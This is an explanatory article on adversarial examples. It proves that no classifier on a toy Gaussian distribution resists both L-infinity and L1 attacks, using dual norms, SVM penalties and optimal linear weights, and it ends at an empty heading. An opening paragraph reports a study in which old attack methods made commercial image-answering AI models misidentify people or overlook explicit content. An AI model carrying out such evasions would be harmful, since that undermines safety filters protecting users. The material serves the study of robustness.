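# Why one classifier cannot resist both L-infinity and L1 attacks: proofs on toy distributions

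## The two attacks and the toy distribution

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda. An attacker then changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier names a different animal. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with this example. Researchers first reported the effect in neural networks in 2013 and have not yet eliminated it. After a decade of work on defences, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still rate neural networks far below human vision in robustness. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used attack methods about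 ten years old against six commercial models that answer questions about images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When they tried to make the models mistake a person's identity or overlook explicit content, their success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

Most successful defences guard against one kind of alteration, and strengthening a model against one kind has sometimes weakened it against another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether a single classifier can resist several kinds at once. Combining separate classifiers, one for each attack, is not a reliable solution, because the combination may resist neither attack. Tramèr and Boneh proved that on a simple artificial distribution, no classifier beats guessing on average against two standard kinds of attack. The proof is short but depends on exact definitions.

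### Measuring a change

Treat an input x as a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, and the attacker's change r as another list of the same length. The classifier then receives x + r. A norm reduces r to a single number, its size, and there are several ways to do that:

- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
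- The L-infinity norm, written L∞, is the largest absolute value among the entries.

For r = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) these come to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. With only four entries the norms stay close together. With many entries they can be very far apart, depending on how the attacker spreads the change:

| Change | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and −0.4 in two of four entries | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 in each of 100 entries | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
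| 1 in a single entry | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows have the same L1 norm, while their L∞ norms differ by a factor of 100.

The perturbation set contains the changes an attacker may make to an input. For an L∞ attack, it contains every r whose L∞ norm is at most ε∞, and for an L1 attack, every r whose L1 norm is at most ε1. The pair (ε∞, ε1) is the budget. An L∞ attacker can change every entry, but none by more than ε∞. An L1 attacker can change a single entry by as much as ε1, but the absolute changes across all entries can sum to at most ε1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats the norm and the limit as part of what robustness means. Likewise, every claim of robustness below applies only to the stated attack and budget.

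Budgets used in practice show how different the two perturbation sets are. CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, each stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The usual L∞ budget for it is 8/255, or about 0.03. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, tested networks at that budget and at an L1 budget of 12. An L∞ attacker who changes every entry by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L1 norm of about 96, eight times the L1 budget. An L1 attacker can change a single entry from 0 to 1, which is about 32 times the L∞ limit. Neither set contains the other, so resistance to one attack does not guarantee resistance to the other.

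### Scoring a classifier under attack

A classifier survives an attack on an input if it gives the correct label after every change in the perturbation set. Its robust accuracy against that attack is the share of inputs on which it survives. Because the attacker can leave an input unchanged, robust accuracy is never higher than clean accuracy, the share of unchanged inputs the classifier labels correctly.

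A trained network's robust accuracy is hard to know exactly. Nobody can try every change in the set, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the failures. As Salvatore and colleagues explain, this gives an upper bound, because a better attack might fool the network on more inputs. One advantage of a toy distribution is that, for simple classifiers, we can work out the worst change by hand.

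There are two natural ways to combine a classifier's robust accuracies against the L∞ and L1 attacks, A∞ and A1. Its average accuracy is (A∞ + A1)/2. Its union accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly under both attacks, which equals its robust accuracy against an attacker who can choose either attack for each input. Tramèr and Boneh regard the union as the more natural measure for security, since a real attacker has no reason to stick to one method, but they use the average because it shows the tension between resisting the two attacks most clearly.

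Union accuracy cannot exceed average accuracy, and going through the inputs one at a time shows why. An input on which the classifier survives both attacks adds a full point to either score. If exactly one attack fools the classifier, the input adds half a point to the average and nothing to the union. If both attacks fool it, the input adds nothing to either. So

average accuracy − union accuracy = ½ × (share of inputs on which exactly one attack works),

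and the right-hand side is never negative. Take ten inputs, and suppose the L∞ attack works on three of them, the L1 attack on four, and two of these inputs are common to both lists. The robust accuracies are 70% and 60%, and their average is 65%. At least one attack works on five inputs, so the union accuracy is 50%. The gap of 15 points is half of the 30% of inputs on which exactly one attack works.

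The same ordering appears in real measurements with three attacks. At the budgets above, plus an L2 budget of 1.5, the network that Jin and colleagues trained with their own method had robust accuracies of 43.4% against L∞, 37.6% against L2 and 52.6% against L1, an average of 44.5%. The union accuracy was 37.5%, just under the lowest of the three.

Because of this inequality, if no classifier's average accuracy can exceed some ceiling, no classifier's union accuracy can exceed it either. A ceiling on union accuracy alone would still allow a classifier to do well against each attack separately, but fail on different inputs for each.

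### Mutually exclusive perturbations

Two perturbation sets are mutually exclusive perturbations, for a given distribution of inputs and labels, if no classifier has better average accuracy against them than guessing. If the two labels are equally likely, a classifier that always answers +1 is right half the time, and no attack can change its answer, so A∞ = A1 = 1/2. The definition therefore requires A∞ + A1 ≤ 1 for every classifier. A classifier that is correct on 97% of inputs under the L∞ attack would then be correct on at most 3% under the L1 attack.

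Tramèr and Boneh's condition, as printed, requires an average error of at least 1/|C|, where |C| is the number of classes. For two classes this is 1/2, the error rate of guessing. For ten classes it is 10%, whereas guessing is wrong 90% of the time. Judging by the surrounding text, the printed threshold is far lower than they intended. The slip does not affect their theorems, which all concern two classes.

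*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more loosely, for attacks whose constraints conflict, so that improving robustness to one inevitably reduces robustness to the other. This condition is much weaker, because a classifier could face such a trade-off at every step of its training and still end with an average accuracy of 80%. Here the term always has the strict meaning and refers to a particular distribution and budget. The budget matters because if both budgets are zero, the attackers can do nothing and average accuracy is just clean accuracy.

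### The distribution

The toy task has two labels and d + 1 input features. To draw one labelled example:

- Choose the label y to be +1 or −1 with equal chance.
- Set x0 = y with probability p0, and x0 = −y otherwise, where p0 is at least 1/2.
- Draw x1, …, xd independently from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some positive constant α.

Given the label, x0 is also independent of the other features. We call x0 the sparse feature because it puts a strong signal about the label into a single coordinate, and we call x1 to xd the dense features. Each dense feature is nearly useless alone, since its mean shifts only from −η to +η between the labels while its standard deviation within each label is 1.

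As a running example, take d = 10,000 and α = 2, so that η = 2/100 = 0.02, and let p0 = 0.977. A classifier that outputs x0 is right 97.7% of the time. A classifier that outputs the sign of x1 is right with probability Φ(0.02), or 50.8%, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

Adding the dense features together changes the picture completely. The sum x1 + … + xd has mean ydη, because the means add. It has variance d, because the features are independent and the variances add too. Its standard deviation is therefore only √d. Divide the sum by √d and call the result z. Then z is normal with variance 1 and mean

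ydη/√d = yη√d = yα.

Suppose the classifier predicts the sign of z. It is correct exactly when yz is positive, and yz is normal with mean α and variance 1, so its accuracy is Φ(α). In the running example, the sum has mean +200 or −200 and standard deviation 100. The classifier errs only when the sum deviates from its mean by more than two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so its accuracy is Φ(2) = 0.977.

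The signal grows in proportion to the number of features, while the noise grows with the square root of that number. A classifier that added up only k of the dense features would have accuracy Φ(η√k), which for η = 0.02 is 57.9% with 100 features and 84.1% with 2,500. Setting η = α/√d makes each dense feature weaker as d increases but keeps their combined accuracy fixed at Φ(α), which is why η is chosen this way.

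The value p0 = 0.977 is chosen to match Φ(2), so that without an attacker, the sparse feature alone and the 10,000 dense features together predict the label equally well. Any difference between them under attack therefore comes from the attack. Their errors are independent, and a classifier that uses both is more accurate than one that uses either alone. By Bayes' rule, the best possible classifier follows the sign of the dense sum when that sum is larger than about 94 in absolute value and follows x0 otherwise. Its clean accuracy is 99.5%.

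### From one attack to two

The toy distribution predates the question about two attacks. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues introduced it in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) to explain why adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, lowers accuracy on clean inputs. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary network had 92.2% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 41.9% but lowered clean accuracy to 79.6%. They wanted to know whether this loss was a defect of the training method or unavoidable with any method.

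On the toy distribution, their Theorem 2.1 shows that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ × p0/(1 − p0) against an L∞ attack with ε∞ ≥ 2η. With p0 = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. More training data cannot remove this limit, because the bound applies to every classifier. In the running example, the classifier with 99.5% clean accuracy has robust accuracy of at most about 21% at ε∞ = 0.04.

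Tsipras and colleagues called the strongly predictive feature "robust" and the weak ones "non-robust", which made sense when considering only L∞ attacks. Tramèr and Boneh used the same distribution, renumbering the features so that the strong one became x0, and observed that these labels depend on the attack. The earlier theorem describes a trade-off between accuracy without an attack and accuracy under one, while theirs describes a trade-off between accuracy under an L∞ attack and accuracy under an L1 attack. *Generalist++* (2025), a paper on training methods, makes the same distinction, calling the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy "outer" and the one between norms "inner".

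The two conflicts reduce accuracy by very different amounts. A defender who worries only about L∞ attacks can rely on x0 alone, because no L∞ attack with ε∞ below 1 can change its sign. In the running example, this lowers clean accuracy from 99.5% to 97.7%, and accuracy stays at 97.7% under attack. Once L1 attacks are also possible, relying on x0 is no longer safe, because an L1 attacker can use the whole budget on x0.

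## Linear classifiers: the dual-norm argument

A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w contains a fixed weight for each feature and b is an offset, and predicts the sign of the score. All the classifiers in the running example have this form. The one that relies on x0 alone gives it weight 1 and every other feature weight 0, while the dense sum gives x0 weight 0 and every other feature weight 1. Since x0 is always +1 or −1, the rule with the best clean accuracy can be written as the sign of 94x0 + x1 + … + xd. For any linear classifier, we can calculate from the weights alone exactly how far an attack of a given size can lower the score.

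### The worst change of a given size

The margin m = y(w·x + b) is the score multiplied by the correct label, and it is positive when the classifier is right. An attacker who adds r to the input changes the margin by y(w·r), and wants to make this change as negative as the budget allows.

Under an L∞ attack of size ε, no entry of r exceeds ε in absolute value, so

|w·r| ≤ |w1||r1| + |w2||r2| + … ≤ ε(|w1| + |w2| + …) = ε‖w‖1.

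The attacker reaches this limit by shifting each feature by −yε if its weight is positive and by +yε if its weight is negative. Each shift lowers the margin by ε|wi|.

Under an L1 attack of size ε, the absolute values of the entries sum to at most ε, so

|w·r| ≤ ‖w‖∞(|r1| + |r2| + …) ≤ ε‖w‖∞.

Here the attacker reaches the limit by spending the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight.

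Both bounds are cases of Hölder's inequality, |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖q‖r‖p, which holds whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm on w is the dual of the norm on r. L∞ and L1 are dual to each other, and L2 is dual to itself. The dual norm of w is the largest value w·r can take when r has size at most 1, so the most an attack of size ε can lower the margin is ε times the dual norm of w.

The same calculation holds approximately for a neural network. As Zhao explains, the gradient of the loss replaces w when the changes are small. The worst L∞ step moves every feature by ε according to the sign of its gradient, an attack called the fast gradient sign method.

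### Robust radii and their product

A linear classifier with margin m on some input therefore withstands every L∞ change smaller than R∞ = m/‖w‖1, every L2 change smaller than R2 = m/‖w‖2, and every L1 change smaller than R1 = m/‖w‖∞. In each norm, a change of exactly this radius can bring the score to zero. Doubling the weights and the offset doubles both the margin and the norms of w, so the radii stay the same.

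The table gives the radii for the running example on a typical input where x0 equals y and every dense feature equals its mean, ηy.

| Classifier | Margin | R∞ | R1 | R2 | R∞ × R1 | R2 squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x0 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dense sum | 200 | 0.02 | 200 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 94x0 + dense sum | 294 | 0.029 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.09 | 4.6 |

The first classifier has an L∞ radius 50 times that of the second, and the second has an L1 radius 200 times that of the first. The third has the best clean accuracy but does poorly in both norms. An L1 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on the coordinate with the single large weight, while an L∞ attacker can perturb every coordinate at once, so the effects of the 10,000 small weights add up.

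In every row the product of R∞ and R1 is at most the square of R2. This holds for all linear classifiers. No weight exceeds ‖w‖∞ in absolute value, so

(‖w‖2)² = |w1||w1| + |w2||w2| + … ≤ ‖w‖∞(|w1| + |w2| + …) = ‖w‖∞‖w‖1.

Dividing m² by each side reverses the inequality and gives R∞ × R1 ≤ (R2)². The two sides are equal exactly when all the nonzero weights have the same absolute value, as in the first two rows. With k such weights, R∞ = R2/√k and R1 = R2√k. Spreading the weight equally over 100 times as many features while keeping the same L2 radius therefore makes the L1 radius ten times as large and the L∞ radius a tenth as large.

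The product inequality alone does not rule out a classifier that resists both attacks. On the typical input, a linear classifier through the origin (b = 0) has an L2 radius of at most √(1 + α²), the Euclidean length of that input, which is about 2.24 in the running example. The product R∞ × R1 is therefore at most 5, but resisting an L∞ attack of size 2η = 0.04 and an L1 attack of size 2 requires a product of only 0.08. To prove a conflict at these attack sizes, we have to use how the signal is divided between x0 and the dense features.

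### Training against noise

The dual norm appeared in the training of linear classifiers before the work on adversarial examples in neural networks. A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), where m is a training sample's margin. The loss is zero when m is at least 1 and rises by one unit for each unit m falls below 1. Training minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights, usually based on their L2 norm. The traditional reason for the penalty is that it limits the classifier's complexity and so prevents overfitting.

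Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, gave a different reason. They proved that training with a norm penalty is equivalent to training without one on samples that an adversary has disturbed. Suppose there are n training samples, and the adversary may shift them by δ1, …, δn as long as the sizes of the shifts sum to at most c. Then for every choice of w and b,

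worst total hinge loss = total hinge loss on the original samples + c × (dual norm of w).

A shift of size s lowers a sample's margin by at most s times the dual norm, and the hinge loss cannot rise by more than the margin falls. Summing over all samples shows that the worst total loss is at most the right-hand side. To show that the adversary can reach this bound, take a sample that the classifier gets wrong. Its margin is below zero, so any further drop raises the loss by the same amount. Shifting only this sample, by c in the worst direction, raises the total loss by c times the dual norm.

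The second half requires a misclassified sample for every choice of weights, so the theorem assumes that no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly. If one does, the adversary may have to use part of a shift to reduce a margin to 1 before the loss starts to rise, and the right-hand side is then only an upper bound.

The theorem also assumes that the adversary has one budget for the whole training set. Xu and colleagues chose this because they considered a separate budget for each sample too conservative. If each of the n samples had its own budget c, the shifts could sum to nc and the penalty could become up to n times as heavy. But an adversary who attacks after training has a fresh budget for every input. The worst hinge loss on a sample with margin m is then max(0, 1 − m + ε × dual norm). Because the dual norm is inside the hinge, a sample with a large enough margin contributes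 nothing. This training problem differs from the theorem's, but the dual norm measures the damage in both.

In *Comment on "robustness and regularization of support vector machines"*, Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013) give a counterexample to a separate theorem in the original paper's appendix and point out that nothing else in that paper depends on the theorem. It concerns kernels, which SVMs use to draw curved boundaries.

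The theorem implies that the choice of penalty depends on the expected noise. The ordinary L2 penalty suits noise with bounded L2 norm, ‖w‖∞ suits noise with bounded L1 norm, and ‖w‖1 suits noise with bounded L∞ norm.

### Even weights or sparse weights

*On security and sparsity of linear classifiers for adversarial settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2016) applies this result to attackers who disguise spam and malware. The penalties that match the two attacks have opposite effects on the weights. A penalty on ‖w‖∞ depends only on the largest weight, so raising a smaller one up to that level does not increase it. Training therefore tends to spread the weight evenly over many features, which leaves an L1 attacker no heavily weighted feature to target. A penalty on ‖w‖1 counts each unit of weight equally, whichever feature it is on. Training then tends to put the weight on the few most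 useful features and set the rest to zero, so an L∞ attacker who changes every feature a little gains little from most of the changes.

To measure how even the weights of a classifier with d features are, Demontis and colleagues used

E = ‖w‖1/(d‖w‖∞).

E equals 1 when all the weights have the same absolute value and 1/d when only one of them is nonzero. The ratio of the radii is R1/R∞ = ‖w‖1/‖w‖∞ = dE, so making the weights more even raises the L1 radius relative to the L∞ radius by the same factor as it raises E.

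They had a practical reason to want sparse weights even against L1 attackers. A classifier with many zero weights takes less memory and computation on a phone or an embedded device, and its decisions are easier to interpret. Their compromise was the octagonal penalty,

(1 − ρ)‖w‖1 + ρ‖w‖∞, with ρ between 0 and 1,

whose name comes from the shape of its unit ball in two dimensions. Raising ρ favours even weights and lowering it favours sparse ones.

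The same expression is the largest drop in score from a change made of two parts, one with L∞ norm up to 1 − ρ and the other with L1 norm up to ρ. The octagonal penalty therefore corresponds to training with noise that combines both types, as a mixed attack does. Mixing gives the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier, because the damage is a weighted average of the damage from the two pure attacks and cannot exceed the larger of them. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for linear classifiers on any distribution.

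### The spam and malware experiments

The doctoral thesis *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Demontis, 2018) describes tests of five SVMs that differed only in their penalty. The penalties were the standard L2 penalty, ‖w‖∞, ‖w‖1, the octagonal penalty, and the elastic net, which combines the L1 norm with the squared L2 norm.

The spam data came from a public collection of about 75,000 emails. Each of 200 features recorded whether a word was present, and the attacker could add or remove words. The malware data consisted of about 11,500 PDF files, with 114 features counting how often certain keywords occurred. Removing a keyword could break the file, so the attacker could only add keywords. In both cases the size of an attack was the number of changes, which makes these L1 attacks.

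For each run, the experimenters drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples, trained on half of them, and attacked every malicious sample in the other half with a growing number of changes, up to 80 for the PDF files and 40 for the emails. They measured how well each classifier still caught malicious samples while wrongly flagging at most 10% of legitimate ones, and averaged the results over five runs. The trained weights looked like this:

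| Penalty | PDF: zero weights | PDF: evenness E | Spam: zero weights | Spam: evenness E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖∞ | 0% | 100% | 4% | 96% |
| L2 (standard) | 0% | 47% | 0% | 37% |
| Octagonal | 69% | 29% | 12% | 88% |
| Elastic net | 55% | 13% | 67% | 6% |
| ‖w‖1 | 91% | 2% | 86% | 4% |

On the PDF data, the L1 radius is 114 times the L∞ radius for the ‖w‖∞ classifier and about twice the L∞ radius for the ‖w‖1 classifier. The ranking of the classifiers under attack agreed with the theory. Detection fell most slowly for the ‖w‖∞ classifier on both datasets, and the octagonal classifier also performed reasonably well.

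The tuning, as well as the penalties, encouraged evenness. The experimenters tuned each SVM to maximise a score that rewarded detection, evenness and sparsity, and for spam they counted evenness twice as much as sparsity. This probably helps explain why the octagonal classifier kept most of its weights nonzero on the spam data, where it saved little computation. On the PDF data, 69% of its weights were zero and it still resisted the attack better than the standard SVM, although its weights were less even. Demontis attributes this to the rule that attackers could only add keywords. E measures evenness across all the weights, but these attackers benefit only from keywords with negative weights, which make a file look harmless.

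Neither experiment included an L∞ attack, so the results do not test the recommendation of sparse weights against L∞ attackers, which follows from the dual-norm bound. The thesis comes closest with a demonstration on a single handwritten 9, which the attacker tried to pass off as an 8 using either an L1 or an L2 change. The ‖w‖∞ and octagonal classifiers withstood only the L1 change, the standard and elastic-net SVMs withstood only the L2 change, and the ‖w‖1 classifier withstood neither. None of the five withstood both attacks, but one image is very little evidence.

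### The conflict on the toy distribution

We can prove that no linear classifier resists both L-infinity and L1 attacks on the toy distribution. Tramèr and Boneh credit Demontis and colleagues with identifying this kind of conflict between dual norms, and the toy distribution makes the argument especially simple.

Take a linear classifier through the origin, with weight w0 on x0 and dense weights that sum to W. Consider the inputs on which x0 agrees with the label, 97.7% of the total in the running example. Their centre is y(1, η, …, η), so their mean margin is

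M = w0 + ηW.

If M is zero or negative, the classifier is already no use on these inputs, so suppose that it is positive. Now compare two attacks:

- The L1 attacker subtracts 2y from x0. This change has L1 norm 2, and it lowers the margin by 2w0.
- The L∞ attacker subtracts 2ηy from every dense feature. This change has L∞ norm 2η, and it lowers the margin by 2ηW.

Together, the two changes would move the centre from y(1, η, …, η) to −y(1, η, …, η), the centre for the opposite label. This would lower the margin by 2w0 + 2ηW = 2M, so at least one of the attacks must lower it by M or more on its own, which removes the whole mean margin.

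The classifier 94x0 + x1 + … + xd has a mean margin of 294. The L1 attack lowers it by 188 and the L∞ attack by 400, a total of 588, which is twice the mean margin. The mean margin stays positive under the L1 attack but not under the L∞ attack. Raising the weight on x0 to 200 increases the mean margin to 400, and each attack then removes exactly 400. With any larger weight on x0, the L1 attack removes more than the mean margin.

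The restriction to inputs with x0 = y only keeps the numbers simple. Over all inputs, the mean of x0 is (2p0 − 1)y, or 0.954y in the running example. The L1 attacker can reverse this mean by subtracting 1.908y, which is within the budget of 2, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Giving the classifier an offset b does not help, because it adds b to the margin for one label and subtracts b for the other, so the average over the two labels stays the same.

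The dual norms extend the result to other budgets. Since w0 is at most ‖w‖∞ and W is at most ‖w‖1, the mean margin M is at most ‖w‖∞ + η‖w‖1. Dividing by M gives a limit on the two radii at the centre:

1/R1 + η/R∞ ≥ 1.

If R1 were greater than 2 and R∞ greater than 2η, each term would be less than 1/2, so the sum would be less than 1. The same reasoning rules out every pair of budgets for which 1/ε1 + η/ε∞ is at most 1. For example, it rules out an L1 budget of 3 with an L∞ budget of 1.5η, since 1/3 + 2/3 = 1.

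This argument concerns mean margins, which do not by themselves determine error rates. If an attack left nine inputs in ten with a margin of +1 and the tenth with −9, the mean margin would be zero and the accuracy 90%. This cannot happen on the toy distribution because the normal noise is symmetric. If the mean margin on the inputs with x0 = y is zero or below, a linear classifier gets at most half of them right. But this result limits robust accuracy against only one of the two attacks. A classifier with 50% accuracy against one and 95% against the other would average 72.5%, which is above the 50% limit for mutually exclusive perturbations.

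The restriction to linear classifiers matters too. In a linear score, the damage from changing x0 is proportional to the size of the change. A nonlinear classifier can replace x0 by its sign, so that even an enormous change to x0 can only flip that sign. Tramèr and Boneh used this to build a classifier that resists budgets of 1.5η and 3, the pair just ruled out for linear classifiers, with a union accuracy of at least 65%. Taking the sign no longer helps at budgets of 2η and 2, where their proof covers every classifier and works directly with error rates.

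## Sparse and dense features: what each attack can destroy

An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can give the dense features the distribution they would have under the opposite label. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can do the same to x0. We call this reversing a feature.

A reversed feature is worse than a useless one, because a classifier that relies on it becomes wrong as often as it was right before. In the running example, the dense sum gives the correct label for 97.7% of clean inputs but only 2.3% of inputs whose dense features the attacker has reversed.

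### The cost of reversing a signal

We define the pooled signal of k independent normal features, each with mean ys and variance 1, as A = s√k. As with the dense features, the sign of their sum predicts the label with accuracy Φ(A), whatever k is. By holding A fixed and varying k, we can compare equally informative groups of features that spread the signal over different numbers of coordinates.

To reverse the whole group, the attacker subtracts 2ys from each feature. This change has k entries of size 2s, and s = A/√k, so its norms are:

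- L∞: 2s = 2A/√k
- L2: 2s√k = 2A
- L1: 2sk = 2A√k

For a pooled signal of A = 2, which gives 97.7% accuracy, the costs are:

| Number of features k | Mean shift s of each | L∞ cost | L2 cost | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 4 | 400 |

An attacker who adapts the change to each input still cannot reverse the group within a smaller norm limit. The changes must move the mean of every feature by 2s, so their average is the constant shift above. The norm of an average is never larger than the largest norm among the changes being averaged, so some of the changes must have a norm at least as large as that of the constant shift.

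Spreading the same signal over 100 times as many features makes the perturbation needed to reverse it ten times smaller in L∞ and ten times larger in L1, while its L2 size stays the same. The last row describes the dense features of the running example. The sparse feature x0 differs slightly from the first row because it takes only the values +1 and −1. Reversing it requires a perturbation of size 2 in every norm, whereas a normally distributed feature with the same accuracy would require one of size 4.

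Whether a feature is robust depends on the attack. An L∞ budget of 0.04 reverses all 10,000 dense features but hardly moves x0. An L1 budget of 2 can reverse x0 but only 50 of the dense features. If the attacker uses it on the dense features, the mean of their sum falls from 200 to 198, and the accuracy of classifying by that sum drops from 97.7% to 97.6%.

An attacker can also go only halfway and subtract ys from each feature, which takes half the budget listed in the table and brings the mean to zero for both labels. The features then contain no information about the label, so no classifier can use them to do better than guessing. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives an example with a pooled signal of 6 and an L∞ budget of 6/√d, which is 0.06 for d = 10,000. Without an attacker, the best classifier errs on about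 one in a billion inputs, whether the signal is in one feature or spread evenly over all of them. The paper prints an error rate of 10⁻⁸, which is about ten times too high. Under attack, the spread-out signal disappears, while a signal in a single feature only shrinks from 6 to 5.94.

The reverse is true of an L1 attacker with a budget of 6, who can erase the single feature but barely weaken the spread-out signal. The best attack on that signal lowers each of the 10,000 means by 0.0006, from 0.06 to 0.0594, which leaves a pooled signal of 5.94.

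### The best weights against one attack

A defender who knows which attack to expect can choose the weights accordingly. When every feature is normal, there is an exact formula for the best choice. Suppose that the features are independent with variance 1 and that their means form the vector yμ. For any linear classifier without an offset, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, give

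robust accuracy = Φ((w·μ − ε × dual norm of w)/‖w‖2).

The numerator is the mean margin after the worst attack, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the margin.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, found the weights that maximise this accuracy when the two labels are equally likely. They also proved that no classifier of any kind does better. Dan and colleagues restated the result in a simpler form. Let z be the point of the perturbation set closest to μ in Euclidean distance. The best weights are then

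w = μ − z, with robust accuracy Φ(‖μ − z‖2).

The result holds for any perturbation set that is closed, convex and symmetric about zero, which includes the L1, L2 and L∞ sets.

No classifier can exceed this accuracy, because an attacker can add −yz to every input. The inputs then have mean y(μ − z) and variance 1 in each coordinate, and the best possible accuracy on such data is Φ(‖μ − z‖2).

To see that the weights μ − z reach it, note that no allowed change r has a larger w·r than z has. If one did, a small step from z towards r would stay inside the perturbation set, because the set is convex, and would end closer to μ. But z is already the closest point. The worst attack therefore lowers the mean margin by w·z and leaves

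w·μ − w·z = w·(μ − z) = (‖w‖2)².

Dividing by the standard deviation ‖w‖2 gives ‖w‖2, so the robust accuracy is Φ(‖w‖2), which is the limit set by the attacker.

Bhagoji and colleagues obtained this as a special case of a theorem about any two distributions. If the attacker can move two inputs with opposite labels to the same point, a classifier can classify at most one of them correctly under attack. When the labels are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is half the largest share of inputs that the attacker can match into such pairs.

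### Thresholded and capped weights

For an L∞ attack, we can find the closest point z one coordinate at a time. If a feature's mean is at most ε∞ in absolute value, z equals the mean in that coordinate and the weight is zero. If the mean is larger, z is ε∞ with the mean's sign, and the weight is the difference between the mean and z. The best weights therefore drop every weak feature and shrink every strong one by ε∞, which is called soft thresholding.

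Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, showed that the same weights are best when one label is more common than the other, if the classifier also has a suitable offset. The offset does not depend on the budget, but the weights shrink as the budget grows, so the classifier increasingly favours the more common label. This proof covers all classifiers only if a single feature carries the signal. Otherwise it shows only that no other linear classifier does better.

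For an L1 attack, the budget is a total that the attacker can divide among the features. The quickest way to bring z closer to μ is to spend it on the largest mean. Once that mean is level with the next largest, the attacker lowers both together, and so on. The result is a cap c on the size of the weights, with c chosen so that

the sum of max(|μi| − c, 0) over all features = ε1.

Features whose means are below c in magnitude keep their full weight, and all others get weight c with the sign of their mean. Thresholding removes the weakest features, while capping limits the weights of the strongest. The two penalties had similar effects in support vector machines, where one favored sparse weights and the other favored even weights.

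Under an L2 attack, the closest point z lies on the line from zero to μ, so the weights stay proportional to μ until the budget is large enough to erase the signal. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that the same classifier is therefore best at every budget below that level, and that a defender loses no clean accuracy by preparing for an attack.

This worked example uses μ = (1, 0.02, …, 0.02), with 10,000 dense features. It is the same as the running example except that x0 is normal with mean y and variance 1, as the theorem requires. On its own, x0 now predicts the label with only 84.1% accuracy.

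Against an L∞ budget of 0.04, thresholding leaves a weight of 0.96 on x0 and zero on everything else. Against an L1 budget of 2, the cap must satisfy

(1 − c) + 10,000 × (0.02 − c) = 2,

so c = 199/10,001, or about 0.0199. Every feature gets this weight, including x0, whose mean is 50 times that of a dense feature. The table compares these two classifiers with the one that is best when there is no attack, whose weights are simply μ.

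| Classifier | Weight on x0 | Weight on each dense feature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L∞, 0.04 | Accuracy under L1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack | 1 | 0.02 | 98.7% | 8.7% | 91.0% |
| Best against L∞ | 0.96 | 0 | 84.1% | 83.1% | 15.9% |
| Best against L1 | 0.0199 | 0.0199 | 97.8% | 2.3% | 97.7% |

The average accuracies over the two attacks are 49.9%, 49.5% and 50.0%. No linear classifier on this distribution can exceed 50%. To prove this, write the accuracies under the L∞ and L1 attacks as Φ(a) and Φ(b). By the formula above,

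a + b = (2w·μ − 0.04‖w‖1 − 2‖w‖∞)/‖w‖2.

If the dense weights sum to W, then 2w·μ = 2w0 + 0.04W, which is at most 2‖w‖∞ + 0.04‖w‖1. So a + b is at most zero, and Φ(a) + Φ(b) is at most Φ(a) + Φ(−a) = 1. An offset does not help, because the same bound applies when we add the accuracy on one label under one attack to the accuracy on the other label under the other attack. The argument from mean margins alone could not rule out an average of 72.5%. This one does for linear classifiers, because with normal noise in every feature, the mean margin and the weights determine the accuracy exactly.

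Under L∞ attacks, the best achievable accuracy falls from 98.7% to 83.6% as the budget rises from 0 to 0.02, the point at which the attacker can erase every dense feature. Doubling the budget to 0.04 lowers accuracy only to 83.1%, because x0 is the one feature left and each further increase barely affects it. Bhagoji and colleagues describe this diminishing effect for L∞ attacks in general.

An L1 attacker uses the first 0.98 of its budget to bring x0 down to the level of the dense features, which lowers the best accuracy from 98.7% to 97.7%. The attacker must spread any further budget across all 10,001 features, so a budget of 100 still leaves an accuracy of 84%. Erasing the whole signal takes a budget of 201.

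### Sparsity as a defence against L∞ attacks

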